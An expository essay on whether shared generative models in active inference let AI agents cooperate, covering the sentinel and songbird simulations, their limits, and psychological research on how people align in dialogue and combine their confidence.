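# Belief sharing and shared generative models as a basis for cooperation among AI agents

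## What does it mean for agents to share a generative model?

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes an agent as having a probabilistic model of its surroundings and keeping the model and its observations in agreement, either by revising its beliefs or by acting on the world. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper funded by the AI company VERSES, proposes the theory as a design for populations of AI agents. The agents would have parts of a world model in common and broadcast their beliefs to one another, and collective intelligence would grow out of this exchange.

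*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a simulation of three sentinels who sit back to back, each with a view of about a third of the horizon, while a stranger who may be friend or foe circles them. If the sentinel who can see the stranger broadcasts its belief about the stranger's position, the other two can look in the right direction before they have seen anything themselves. For this to work, the three must already have a good deal in common, such as the same way of dividing up positions and the same code for announcing them. Much of the argument over the proposal is about how much the sentinels must have in common, and in particular whether they must want the same things.

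### The parts of the model

A generative model is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce its observations. Hidden states are those the agent has to infer. For example, a sentinel registers contrast in its field of view and concludes that someone is there. When there are finitely many possible states and observations, as in most of the simulations discussed below, the model has four parts, which *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a technical synthesis, and most later papers label with letters.

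| Part | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, likelihood | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | How often the detector reads "close" when the stranger is close |
| B, transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action | A stranger walking clockwise will be one position further round |
| C, prior preferences | The probability that the agent assigns in advance to the observations it will bring about | "Being caught" has a probability near zero |
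| D, initial beliefs | The probability of each state before the first observation | All positions are equally likely |

(Notation varies. The sentinel paper uses a capital C for something else and writes preferences with a small c.)

Three of the four multiply together into an account of how a sequence of states s and observations o comes about under a plan π, which the literature calls a policy:

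P(o, s | π) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π) × ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ)

D supplies the first factor, B the second and A the third. C does not appear here; the agent uses it only when ranking its plans.

### Updating beliefs

Suppose a sentinel thinks it equally likely that a bush hides a fox or hides nothing, and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The sensor reports a fox. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

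(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

With many states and many time steps the sum in the denominator becomes too large to compute. Active inference agents therefore search for an approximate belief Q, and they choose the one with the lowest variational free energy:

F = complexity − accuracy = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so complexity is the amount by which the agent has changed its belief. Accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation, averaged over Q. In the fox example, a sentinel that ignores the sensor and stays at 0.5 has a free energy of 0.92. A sentinel that becomes certain also has a free energy of 0.92, because its complexity and accuracy are both higher by the same amount. The correct belief, 0.8, has the lowest possible free energy, 0.69. This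 minimum equals the surprise of the reading, −ln 0.5, which is why free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

The 80% in the example is a simple case of precision, the reliability that an agent assigns to a source of information. A sensor that was right half the time would have left the belief at 0.5, and one that was right 99% of the time would have moved it to 0.99. For continuous quantities, precision is the inverse of the variance, and each estimate is weighted by its precision when estimates are combined. If a sentinel estimates that the fox is 10 metres away with precision 2, and a neighbour reports 16 metres with precision 1, the combined estimate is 12 metres. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes precision more generally as what determines the relative influence of the different distributions in a model. Precision is itself an assumption, and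 an agent can overestimate how reliable a source is.

### Choosing plans

An agent cannot compute the free energy of observations that have not yet arrived, so it scores each plan by an expected free energy, averaged over the observations it predicts:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Risk, the term that contains C, is the distance between the observations the agent predicts under the plan and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (entropy, H) that would remain about what the agent will observe even if it knew the hidden state. Switching on the light in a dark room lowers ambiguity. Plans with lower G become more probable. G can also be split into expected information gain and expected value, so plans have a low G when they are expected to yield preferred observations, useful information or both.

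### The boundary between two agents

Each agent also needs a boundary, which the theory calls a Markov blanket. Parr and colleagues divide a system into external states, internal states, and the sensory and active states between them. External states affect internal states only through the sensory states, and internal states affect external states only through the active states.

Friston and colleagues point out in the sentinel paper that if the sentinels could add one another's beliefs directly to their own, it would no longer make sense to speak of individual agents. To remain three agents, they have to express their beliefs through something observable, such as a call, and each listener has to infer the belief from it. "Sharing a generative model" therefore always means that each agent has its own model and that these models partly match, not that several agents consult one model.

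### Four things that can match

Agents can match in their current beliefs, as when two sentinels both assign a probability of 0.8 to the fox being in the bush. This match may last only until the next observation, and it covers only some of their beliefs. The sentinels share beliefs about where the fox is, but not about where each of them is looking.

Agents may also have the same model of how the world works, that is, the same A and B. They can still hold quite different current beliefs. For example, three sentinels with identical models disagree whenever they face different ways, and they would have nothing to tell each other if they agreed.

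A common language also requires the same mapping from beliefs to messages, which agents in the same world can lack. In one simulation, sentinels that started without a code developed one, but its "words" differed from those of an earlier group, so members of the two groups could not have understood each other.

Lastly, the agents may have the same preferences (C). Even then, their aims can conflict, as when two foragers with identical C arrays each prefer "I get the apple."

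Papers on groups of agents often assume several of these matches together. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for this in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, and their own simulation shows how little some of the matches achieve. Two agents on a 3×3 grid both preferred to eat, were certain that an apple lay in the bottom-right corner, and did not know whether there were apples anywhere else. Both walked to the corner, where only one could have the apple. The researchers then gave one agent a separate model of the other's beliefs and goals. That agent predicted that the other would take the known apple, searched a different square and found another apple there. The pair did better without exchanging messages or relying on a common model. These are illustrative runs on a tiny grid, without statistics, and the researchers told the agent with the extra model what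 the other wanted. Still, the first run shows that agents can agree completely about where the food is and get in each other's way because of it.

### From shared beliefs to shared goals

Most theories of decision separate an agent's beliefs from its desires, but active inference expresses both as probabilities. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome corresponds to its prior log probability, so the theory needs no separate quantity for reward. An agent that wants to be warm predicts in advance that it will be warm, holds firmly to that prediction, and acts to make it true.

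Treating goals as beliefs is elegant, but it makes it dangerously easy to infer that agents that come to share beliefs by talking to each other will also come to share goals.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) contrasts two kinds of belief. An agent's beliefs about where a plan will lead depend on what it has learned about the world. Its preference distribution, C, is the same whatever the plan, and a designer generally has to specify it in advance because these agents mostly cannot learn what they ought to want. A sentinel that hears "fox on the left" revises its belief about the fox but does not change C. A second fox that overheard and understood the call would form the same belief and use it differently.

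An agent's preferences affect what it learns. Torresan and colleagues trained four groups of ten agents on the same small grid with the same target square, and varied only how sharply the preferences favoured a goal and whether they also set intermediate goals. With sharp preferences and intermediate goals, every agent reached the target from the eighth of 200 episodes onwards. Without intermediate goals, the agents kept making mistakes but explored more of the grid. So agents that start with different preferences may well explore different parts of the world and end up with different world models. The experiment gives no reason to expect that sharing a world model would make agents' preferences converge.

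Researchers disagree about whether active inference has room for desire. Critics argue that desire fits the theory badly because it does not have the form of a belief. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) replies that the two need not be separated, because desire is itself a layered inference, running from the agent's general affective state down to its confidence in particular courses of action. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) concede that the mathematics has no term called desire but argue that the theory is still compatible with the everyday view that people act on beliefs and desires. The dispute matters less for the design of artificial agents, because discrete models encode preferences in a separate array, C, so two agents can have the same A, B and D but different C.

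### What the proposal claims

The white paper's abstract proposes a formal account of collective intelligence "that rests on shared narratives and goals". The body states that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models". In related work, *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) set out to formalise a group's shared goals using a shared generative model.

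To explain why a common model matters, Friston and colleagues ask readers of the white paper to imagine a large dark room. Someone alone in it feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people who call out what they feel reach that conclusion much faster, provided they all have the notions of tail, leg and trunk and words for them. The example is a persuasive case for pooling evidence, but it doesn't address shared goals, because the people in the room want only to know what is there. The simulation of the sentinels has the same limitation. The sentinels choose where to look based only on the information they expect to gain, so they have no interests that could clash.

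The white paper contains qualifications that its slogan leaves out. It holds that interacting agents will come to share a generative model "or at least some factors" of one, which leaves open whether preferences are among those factors. It calls for a network of diverse individuals and warns against uniformity. It treats AI alignment as part of a broader capacity to take another's perspective and to understand the world similarly enough for "coordinated action", but it also warns of bad equilibria that resemble predator and prey. A predator may model its prey very well without cooperating with it. The paper's table of progress rates the theory of shared intelligence as established and a working proof of principle as "aspirational".

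The elephant and the sentinels illustrate coordination, which means actions that fit together, whatever each agent wants. Drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road, and each does so to stay alive. Cooperation here means acting for a joint benefit even when an agent could gain by not doing so. If a sentinel's alarm call would draw the hawk towards it, the sentinel does better to slip away in silence. It cooperates if it calls anyway for the sake of the others. Pitliya and colleagues use the word "cooperation" for their foragers, but the agent that searched elsewhere gave up nothing, since it expected to lose the race for the first apple and its preferences covered only its own reward.

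Other active inference researchers explicitly build in concern for other agents' welfare. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gives each agent a model of its opponent and an expected free energy that directly weights the opponent's welfare. This weight is an addition to the agent's objective, and agreement about the state of the world does not supply it. It is an empirical question whether agents that come to share beliefs, a world model and a language also come to care about each other's outcomes as a result, or whether someone always has to add that concern separately.

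## How can two agents communicate by synchronising their models?

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) propose that two agents can infer each other's beliefs from their calls by synchronising. If both have the same model of how a song unfolds and each listens to the other, the states of their models synchronise, and each agent can predict what the other will sing next. Friston and Frith demonstrate this with two simulated songbirds, which have since become the standard illustration of communication in active inference.

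### Synchronised chaos

The mathematics comes from the study of chaotic systems, which follow exact rules but are unpredictable in the long run because tiny differences grow. The best-known example is the Lorenz system, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963 in work on the weather:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

With the usual settings (σ = 10, r = 28, b = 8/3), the point (x, y, z) circles one wing of a butterfly-shaped region, crosses to the other at irregular intervals and never repeats its path. Two copies of the system that start a millionth of a unit apart are in quite different places after about 20 units of time.

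Suppose the second copy can now observe the first and correct itself. It still follows its own equations, but it also moves towards the first copy at a speed of k times the distance between them. Without this correction, a small gap between the copies grows at a rate of about 0.9 per unit of time. If k is above 0.9, the gap closes, and both copies continue to behave chaotically but in synchrony.

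In generalised synchrony, the state of one system becomes some function of the state of the other. The two paths need not look alike, but anyone who knew the function could work out the state of one system from the other. Identical synchrony is the special case in which the two states are equal. A plot of one system against the other is then a tangle before coupling and a straight diagonal line afterwards. Friston and Frith also mention the pendulum clocks of the seventeenth-century scientist Christiaan Huygens, which came to swing in time because they hung from the same beam and each moved it slightly. Clocks are not chaotic, but they influence each other, as the birds do.

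Prediction error couples the two agents. The listener runs its own model forward and corrects it whenever the sound differs from the model's prediction. The correction is larger when the listener assigns more precision to the sound, so precision plays the role of k. A listener that gives no weight to what it hears will drift out of sync with the speaker, however good its model is.

This arrangement also avoids an infinite regress. If everything one agent senses comes from a second agent, the first has to model the second, which is modelling the first, and so on. The birds avoid this because each models the song, not the other bird, and uses that model in the same way whichever bird is singing.

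### The simulated songbird

Each bird's model consists of two Lorenz systems, one above the other. One state of the lower system sets the pitch of the bird's voice, between two and five kilohertz, and another sets the volume. The upper system runs about ten times more slowly and changes the parameters of the lower one, so that the bird is sometimes silent and sometimes produces bursts of chirps.

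To show that such a bird anticipates what it hears, Friston and Frith played it a song with the last chirps missing. Prediction error surged when the song broke off. The bird briefly "heard" a chirp at about the time the next one was due, though at too low a pitch.

The bird uses the same model to sing. The model predicts the sound of the next chirp and how the vocal muscles will feel while producing it. Sensations of an agent's own body and movements are called proprioceptive. Reflexes then move the muscles until the feeling matches the prediction, so the bird sings because it predicts that it is singing. The precision of the proprioceptive errors sets how strongly the reflexes respond. When this precision is close to zero, the bird follows a song without joining in.

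### Why a singer has to listen less

Strengthening the reflexes is not enough to produce a song. Friston and Frith state precisions as natural logarithms, so log-precisions of 0 and 2 mean precisions of 1 and about 7.4. When they raised the proprioceptive log-precision of a lone bird from −8 to 8 and left its hearing at 2, the bird made faint, high-pitched noises with none of the song's structure. This happened because muscles take time to respond, so the song always reached the bird's ears slightly later than its model predicted. Because the bird trusted its ears, it kept revising its beliefs to explain the discrepancy, which disrupted its next movements. People have similar trouble speaking when they hear their own voice with a delay.

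Lowering the log-precision of hearing from 2 to 0 restored the song. Friston and Frith call this sensory attenuation and explain more generally why an agent needs it to act. An agent moves by holding firmly to the prediction that it is moving. Until the movement begins, its senses indicate that it is still, and if it gave this evidence full weight, it would drop the prediction and not move.

They conclude that one can either talk or listen, but not both at the same time. That is a little too strong, even for their own model, because they point out that a bird could instead include the delay in its model, and that a singer with attenuated hearing can still notice its mistakes.

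### Alone and together

In the duet, each bird listens for two seconds and then sings for two seconds, and one sings while the other listens. A companion paper, Friston and Frith's *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015), gives the settings, which differ from those of the lone bird:

| Bird | Proprioceptive log-precision | Auditory log-precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, garbled song | 8 | 2 |
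| Alone, clear song | 8 | 0 |
| In the duet, listening | −8 | 2 |
| In the duet, singing | 0 | −2 |

When a bird in the duet switches from listening to singing, the weight on its hearing falls by a factor of about 55, and the weight on its muscle sense rises by a factor of about 3,000. The log-precision of the upper level stays at 4.

The two birds had identical models but started from random states. Friston and Frith first placed them out of earshot of each other. Each sang a good song, but the songs were unrelated because chaos made the two models diverge. During its listening turns, each bird heard only silence, and the fast level of its model fell to zero. The slow level kept going and restarted the song at the next singing turn.

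When the birds could hear each other, they synchronised almost at once. By the end of its first two seconds of listening, the second bird's expectations nearly matched the singer's, and it took up the song where the first had stopped. It used its own model to continue the song rather than repeating what it had heard, and the first bird could follow because the two models were now in the same state. When Friston and Frith plotted the slow states of one bird against those of the other, the path, which had been tangled in the first run, now lay along the diagonal, where the two birds' states are equal.

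The sentinels in the previous section shared beliefs about a stranger but could still have wanted different things. In the birds' case, the expectations that let a bird follow the song also make it sing, so birds that synchronise their expectations also synchronise what they are trying to do. Friston and Frith therefore describe these as "our" expectations rather than either bird's own. However, the researchers gave both birds the disposition to produce this song, and neither bird could gain anything by spoiling it.

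### Learning a partner's song

In the companion paper, Friston and Frith studied what happens when the birds' models differ at the start. A parameter θ sets how strongly the slow level of a bird's model controls the fast one. At θ = 1 the song is rich and varied, and as θ falls towards zero it becomes simpler and stops being chaotic. The first bird started with a θ of 0.5 and the second with a θ of 1. After each of 32 one-second exchanges, both birds updated their estimates of θ by Bayes' rule.

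At first the birds predicted each other badly, and their states strayed far from the diagonal. Over the following exchanges, their estimates of θ converged as the first bird's moved towards the second's. Both birds began to sing fairly rich songs, and they synchronised. The estimates changed in steps, mostly while a bird was listening, because a singing bird attenuates the errors it would otherwise learn from.

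Birds that could not hear each other learned to be silent, because the best explanation of silence is a model that produces no song. Both birds, including the accomplished singer, sang simpler and simpler warbles and had stopped altogether by about the sixteenth exchange.

This result complicates an argument that Friston and Frith make in both papers, that agents minimising prediction error will converge on the same model because sharing one reduces their errors. That may be true, but minimising error does not favour a rich song over no song, since two silent birds within earshot would also predict each other perfectly.

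### A duet that fails

The birds' model has a single region in which its states can settle, so birds that couple strongly enough end up in the same place. In *A broken duet*, Medrano and Sajid (2024) study a model with two such regions. They set the Lorenz parameters to σ = 0.12, r = 0 and b = −0.6, which splits the butterfly into separate wings, so a path that starts on one wing stays there. The wings represent two interpretations of an ambiguous word, such as "sheep" and "ship" in an unfamiliar accent. The listener hears a single signal, 0.5y + z, which leaves out x, the coordinate that separates the wings most clearly. The speaker starts on one wing and the listener at the mirror-image point on the other.

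Medrano and Sajid then varied two precisions of the listener, setting each to 1 or to about 55. Internal precision is the listener's confidence in its model of how the word unfolds. External precision is its confidence in its predictions of the sound, and determines how strongly it reacts when the sound departs from them. With low external precision, the listener moved to the speaker's wing, whatever its internal precision. With high external precision, it followed the sound closely but failed to settle on the right interpretation. In a wider sweep of settings, internal precision alone made little difference, while higher external precision generally worsened the listener's beliefs about the speaker's state.

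The simulated listener with high external precision can be compared to a native speaker with rigid expectations of how words should sound, and the more successful listeners to non-native speakers with flexible ones. The rigid listener accounts for every detail of the sound and overfits, while the flexible listeners tolerate small mismatches and so find the right meaning. This is only an analogy, since the simulations were not fitted to data from people.

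In these runs, the speaker and listener use the same equations but start with different beliefs. When the listener is too sensitive to the sound, that difference is enough to stop their beliefs from converging. Identical models therefore guarantee a common interpretation only if the model allows just one, and most useful models of the world allow many. High precision on incoming sound lets the birds synchronise, but here it helps sustain the misunderstanding.

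A real speaker could notice the confusion and rephrase, but the speaker in this model cannot, because influence runs only from speaker to listener. The model also fixes the precisions. Medrano and Sajid suggest letting both parties adjust them until their beliefs synchronise, but they did not simulate this.

### What the birds have from the start

The main objection, which Friston and Frith concede, is that the simulations worked only because both birds had the same generative model. The learning experiment barely relaxes this assumption, since the birds differed in one parameter and shared the equations, the slow "narrative" behind the song, the voice and the timetable. Friston and Frith needed several attempts to find a parameter that the birds could learn efficiently. They call the result a proof of principle that learning can produce synchrony, but caution that the simulations merely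 illustrate what can happen when such systems learn from each other.

The timetable is a large assumption too. A bird would have to know when to listen and when to sing, and Friston and Frith acknowledge that they left this out. In later presentations, turn-taking looks more like a result than an assumption. Lundh (2026) describes one such rule in a review of Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. A bird that hears the song it predicts has no error to resolve and can keep quiet, but when the song stops, it has to start singing. This rule does not settle which of two identical birds should begin when both hear silence. The question did not arise in the 2015 duet because the researchers had fixed the turns in advance.

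A more recent simulation applies the idea to discrete models, which have separate arrays for likelihoods and transitions. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on 36 seconds of jazz piano, which it compressed into 16 events of about one bar each. When they played the recording back, the model's predictions synchronised with it almost instantly. They describe this as a discrete analogue of generalised synchrony, with the predictions as one musician's playing and the recording as the accompanist's. But the model had learned its music from the same recording, and a recording cannot adapt to its partner, so the simulation shows fast recognition of a familiar piece rather than two players finding a common one.

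The duet explains how agents that already have the same model, but are in different states, can align their states through sound alone, without either agent having to represent how the other sees it. This is useful for artificial agents, because designers can give them copies of one model. It helps much less with agents from different makers, whose models may differ in structure as well as in one parameter. Lundh remarks that discrepancies between different people's models seem further from the existing literature on the theory.

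### What the song is about

Friston and Frith say that they ascribe no meaning or syntax to the birds' exchange. The hidden states that the birds infer are states of the song itself, which refers to nothing else. A bird therefore cannot be wrong about the world, even when it is out of sync with its partner.

Once a song refers to something, two birds can synchronise on a false belief, as when one mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and the other matches its alarm call. Predicting the sound accurately also doesn't show that the listener has understood it. In a further simulation, Medrano and Sajid had the speaker switch abruptly from one interpretation to the other. The listener's prediction error soon returned to zero, at least when the switch was to the interpretation it expected. Medrano and Sajid warn that the listener may have been predicting the sound again without having identified the right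 interpretation. Agents could even synchronise on mutual defection, each correctly expecting the other to cheat.

Friston and Frith reply that nobody has a better test. Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, has always faced the problem that a reader cannot look into the author's mind to check a reading, and people in conversation face the same problem. A listener can only use an interpretation to predict what the speaker will do next, and revise it when the prediction fails. In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith imagine Karl explaining free energy to Chris. Chris learns from his prediction errors that he has not quite grasped the idea, and Karl learns the same about Chris from his own errors. By the end, Chris's concept of free energy has changed a lot and Karl's has changed a little.

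This is a good answer to the objection that synchrony is the wrong kind of evidence, but it works only where a wrong interpretation eventually leads to a wrong prediction. Karl can ask Chris to apply the concept to a new case, whereas the listener in the broken duet hears one ambiguous signal and can't ask anything. The answer also concerns whether Chris has understood Karl's theory, which he could do perfectly even if the theory were false.

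Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, also define successful communication as a synchronisation of beliefs, but they use a question game rather than birdsong to model language. An agent asks about the shapes, colours and positions of objects in a scene until it can answer questions about the scene correctly. The words in this game refer to the scene, and an observer can check the agent's final belief against it. The words have this content because the researchers built hidden states for objects, topics and words into the model, so the game still assumes a common vocabulary.

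Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020), in *A World Unto Itself*, suggest how such a vocabulary could arise. They propose that humans have evolved a prior belief that their minds are aligned with those of other people, and that they communicate to gather evidence for it. This communication gets its content from joint attention, in which two people attend to the same object and both know that they do. Infants start pointing things out to others at around 9 to 12 months, and are dissatisfied if an adult does not look at the object and share their reaction. Over many such episodes, people build common ground and settle on words for what they have attended to together.

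In this account, precision also determines who changes whom. A person with vague expectations gives more weight to what others do and shifts towards their firmer expectations, as children do with adults. Vasil and colleagues cite the birds' learning experiment as an example, saying that the second bird taught the first because it had more precise beliefs about θ. The original paper gives only one prior precision, 64, and does not state that it differed between the birds.

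The account includes some protection against bad partners. People learn to assign low precision to anyone who repeatedly fails to provide evidence of alignment, and so come to ignore them. Vasil and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of an experiment in which 12-month-olds pointed less and less for an unresponsive adult. This filters out partners who are unhelpful or hard to predict, but a partner who is friendly, confident and mistaken would pass, and would have more influence than a hesitant one who was right. Lundh's review shows a similar gap in its two ways to reduce a discrepancy between two people's beliefs. One person can adopt the other's view or persuade the other to adopt theirs, and both remove the discrepancy regardless of who is right.

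Vasil and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has little direct evidence, and they support it mainly with existing studies of infants, language and brain activity. The proposal also assumes a motive to cooperate. They trace the prior belief in alignment to ancestors who had to forage together, and illustrate it with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter does best if both go for the stag, so once they trust each other to do so, neither has a reason to mislead the other.

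## Does human conversation work by converging on a shared model?

People who talk to each other often end up describing things in the same way, and psychologists disagree about how this happens. Some think that speakers pick up each other's words and grammar automatically, and that their understanding of the situation converges as a result. Others think that speakers make a deliberate effort to check what the other person has understood. The evidence supports parts of both accounts, but copying a partner more closely does not reliably help people understand each other or perform better.

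### The maze game

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, recorded pairs of Glasgow students playing a computer game from separate rooms. Both players saw a maze of boxes joined by paths, but each saw only their own position and goal. Gates blocked some paths. To change which of their gates were open, a player needed the partner to move onto a "switch" box, which was marked only on the player's own screen. Players therefore had to find out where their partner was and guide them to a switch box.

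The 29 pairs played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations. In 36.8% of these, the speaker traced a path ("go two along and two up"), and in 23.4% they used coordinates ("I'm at C 4"). In others, they located a box within a particular line or picked out a shape in the maze. Different pairs used the same words differently, so "row" might mean a horizontal line to one pair and a vertical line to another. Within a pair, however, the players were consistent. If one said "third row two along", the other typically gave the next location in the same style. They rarely discussed which style to use.

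### Automatic alignment

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, attribute this convergence to a largely automatic process they call interactive alignment. It works through priming, which means that people are more likely to use an expression they have just heard. They cite an experiment by Branigan and colleagues in which a participant and an actor took turns describing pictures. When the actor said "the cowboy offering the robber the banana", the participant tended to use the same construction for the next picture, rather than one ending in "to the robber". The effect was considerably stronger when both descriptions used the same verb.

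Pickering and Garrod infer that alignment at one level promotes alignment at others, which they call percolation. When speakers share words, they become more likely to share grammar and meanings, and eventually they have similar situation models. A situation model is a person's picture of what the conversation is about, including who is involved, where and when things happen, and what people intend. Both speakers process everything either of them says, so they keep adding the same information to their models. Like the songbirds in the previous section, each speaker can use one model both to speak and to understand, without representing what the other believes.

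Some experiments support the claim that people often do without such a representation. Speakers under time pressure ignored what they knew about the listener's view of a scene, and listeners at first considered objects they knew the speaker could not see. In another study, however, listeners looked less at an object from the earliest stages of comprehension if they knew the speaker was unaware of it. Pickering and Garrod reply that the task in this study was repetitive and listeners were told explicitly who knew what, so they could easily develop a strategy that people would not normally use in conversation.

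### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark gives shared knowledge a larger role. In his account, conversation partners keep track of their common ground, which is what they both know and take each other to know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call adding to it grounding. A speaker's contribution is complete only when the listener has given evidence of understanding it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara understood it.

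Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding and do not assume it from silence. Listeners can provide this evidence by nodding, saying "uh huh", continuing to pay attention or giving a relevant reply. This does not lead to an endless chain of acknowledgements, because a relevant reply shows that the listener has understood and also moves the conversation on. People also stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their current purposes. They try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener help improve it.

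Experiments by Brennan and Clark (1996) suggest that people remember what they have agreed with a particular partner. Pairs matched pictures on cards. When a set contained several kinds of shoe, speakers needed a specific name such as "loafer". Later, when the set had only one shoe, they often kept saying "loafer" to the same partner, although "shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they were more likely to return to the simpler name. Brennan and Clark use the term "conceptual pact" for such a temporary agreement about how to think of an object. Priming explains why a speaker keeps using a recent word, but less easily why a change of listener matters. Researchers still debate how closely these pacts are tied to particular partners.

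### When the same words hide different models

Both accounts allow for misunderstandings, and one of the maze dialogues contains a good example. One player counted the boxes and the other counted the links between them, so the first called a position "two along" when the second called it "one along". They appeared to agree early on, but didn't sort out the difference until about 30 utterances later.

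Pickering and Garrod argue that people can usually repair a mismatch between their models without working out what the other person believes. A listener who cannot fit a description into their own model repeats it as a question or rephrases it, and the speaker tries again. People have to reason about each other's knowledge only when this fails. In *The interactive-alignment model*, their reply to critics, they still argue that modelling the other person plays a minimal role. However, even simple repair depends on someone noticing the mismatch.

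Later work on the maze game gives repair a more central role. Mills and Healey (2008), in *Semantic negotiation in dialogue*, report that players tend to abandon the descriptions they use most at first. In a typical sequence, a player starts with "the piece of the maze sticking out" and after 45 minutes says "6,1". Priming should have the opposite effect, because each use of a description encourages the next. When players run into trouble, they go back to describing shapes and paths, even if they have recently been using coordinates more often. They also match each other's descriptions more closely, so close matching can be a sign of trouble.

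Mills and Healey also discuss a 1994 experiment by Garrod and Doherty. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners within a small community. Community members were less coordinated at first and used a wider variety of descriptions. By the later games, they had all converged on coordinates and matched each other more consistently than the fixed pairs did. Mills and Healey think encountering different usages helped, because players had to detect and resolve the differences.

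### Are two heads better than one?

Maze players have to agree on what their words mean, but partners may also need to decide which of them is right. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied this with a visual task. Two people each saw two brief displays of six striped patches, and in one of the displays a single patch had slightly higher contrast. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then they learned the correct answer.

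The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply a person's choices change as the difference in contrast grows. They compared four models of what the partners might share. The table gives the sensitivity each model predicts for a pair whose better member has a sensitivity of 1.

| What the partners share or learn | Pair's sensitivity | Other member: 1 | Other member: 0.5 | Other member: 0.2 |
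| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only their choices, tossing a coin if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Their choices, and from feedback who is more accurate | max(s₁, s₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| What they saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

In the confidence model, each person's confidence depends on the contrast difference they perceived, divided by the noise in their own perception. Dividing makes the noise equally large for everyone but leaves the signal proportional to sensitivity. When two people add these values, the combined signal is proportional to the sum of their sensitivities, s₁ + s₂, and the noise grows by a factor of √2. The weaker observer contributes as much noise as the stronger one but less signal. A pair should therefore beat its better member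 only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's. If the partners could share what they saw and its precision separately, they could give the weaker observer less weight, and the pair would never do worse than its better member.

In the first experiment, the members of all 15 pairs had similar ability, and the pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members. This ruled out the two models without shared confidence. In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, varying this from trial to trial. Pairs still beat their better member when the noise was equal. When only one person's display was noisy, pairs did not reliably benefit on average, and most of the pairs whose members differed most in sensitivity did worse than their better member. The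 confidence model fitted these results, but the model in which people share what they saw and how reliable it was predicted better performance than the pairs achieved.

Two more experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who could see each other's choices and learn the correct answers, but could not talk, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk did benefit, though they never learned the correct answers. So people can gain from telling each other how sure they are, even without feedback. Bahrami and colleagues cannot rule out that participants shared more than confidence but used the extra information poorly. Either way, the unequal pairs show that a partner's confidence can be a poor guide to how much weight the partner deserves.

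### Less copying than expected

Most of the evidence for grammatical priming comes from laboratory tasks that restrict what people can say. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for the same effect in two collections of everyday British conversation, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people. They compared the grammar of each turn with that of the partner's five preceding turns. To estimate chance similarity, they also paired each speaker's turns with random turns from other conversations. They controlled for repeated words, because people who reuse a word often reuse some of the grammar that goes with it.

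Speakers repeated the grammar of their partner's last turn less than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger one. It rose to about chance for turns further apart. Speakers also did not repeat their own grammar more than chance would predict. Healey and colleagues explain that people reuse words in new constructions to disagree, elaborate or move on. For example, when one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other replies "Oh bugger Eileen!"

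The differences are small, and the study measures a general tendency, so some constructions may still be primed. The study also does not measure situation models. The two speakers above clearly have the same Eileen in mind, even though they use different grammar and seem to feel differently about her. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the route Pickering and Garrod propose than against the idea that speakers reach a shared picture of the situation.

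A more selective kind of alignment may be useful. In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Fusaroli and colleagues analysed the conversations of pairs working on a joint perceptual task. Pairs who converged on vocabulary relevant to the task performed better, but pairs who copied each other's language more in general did not. This is a correlation, so good performance may also have helped pairs to settle on their terms. The finding fits with the results on shared confidence, because a partner can't make much use of "fairly sure" without knowing how sure that is.

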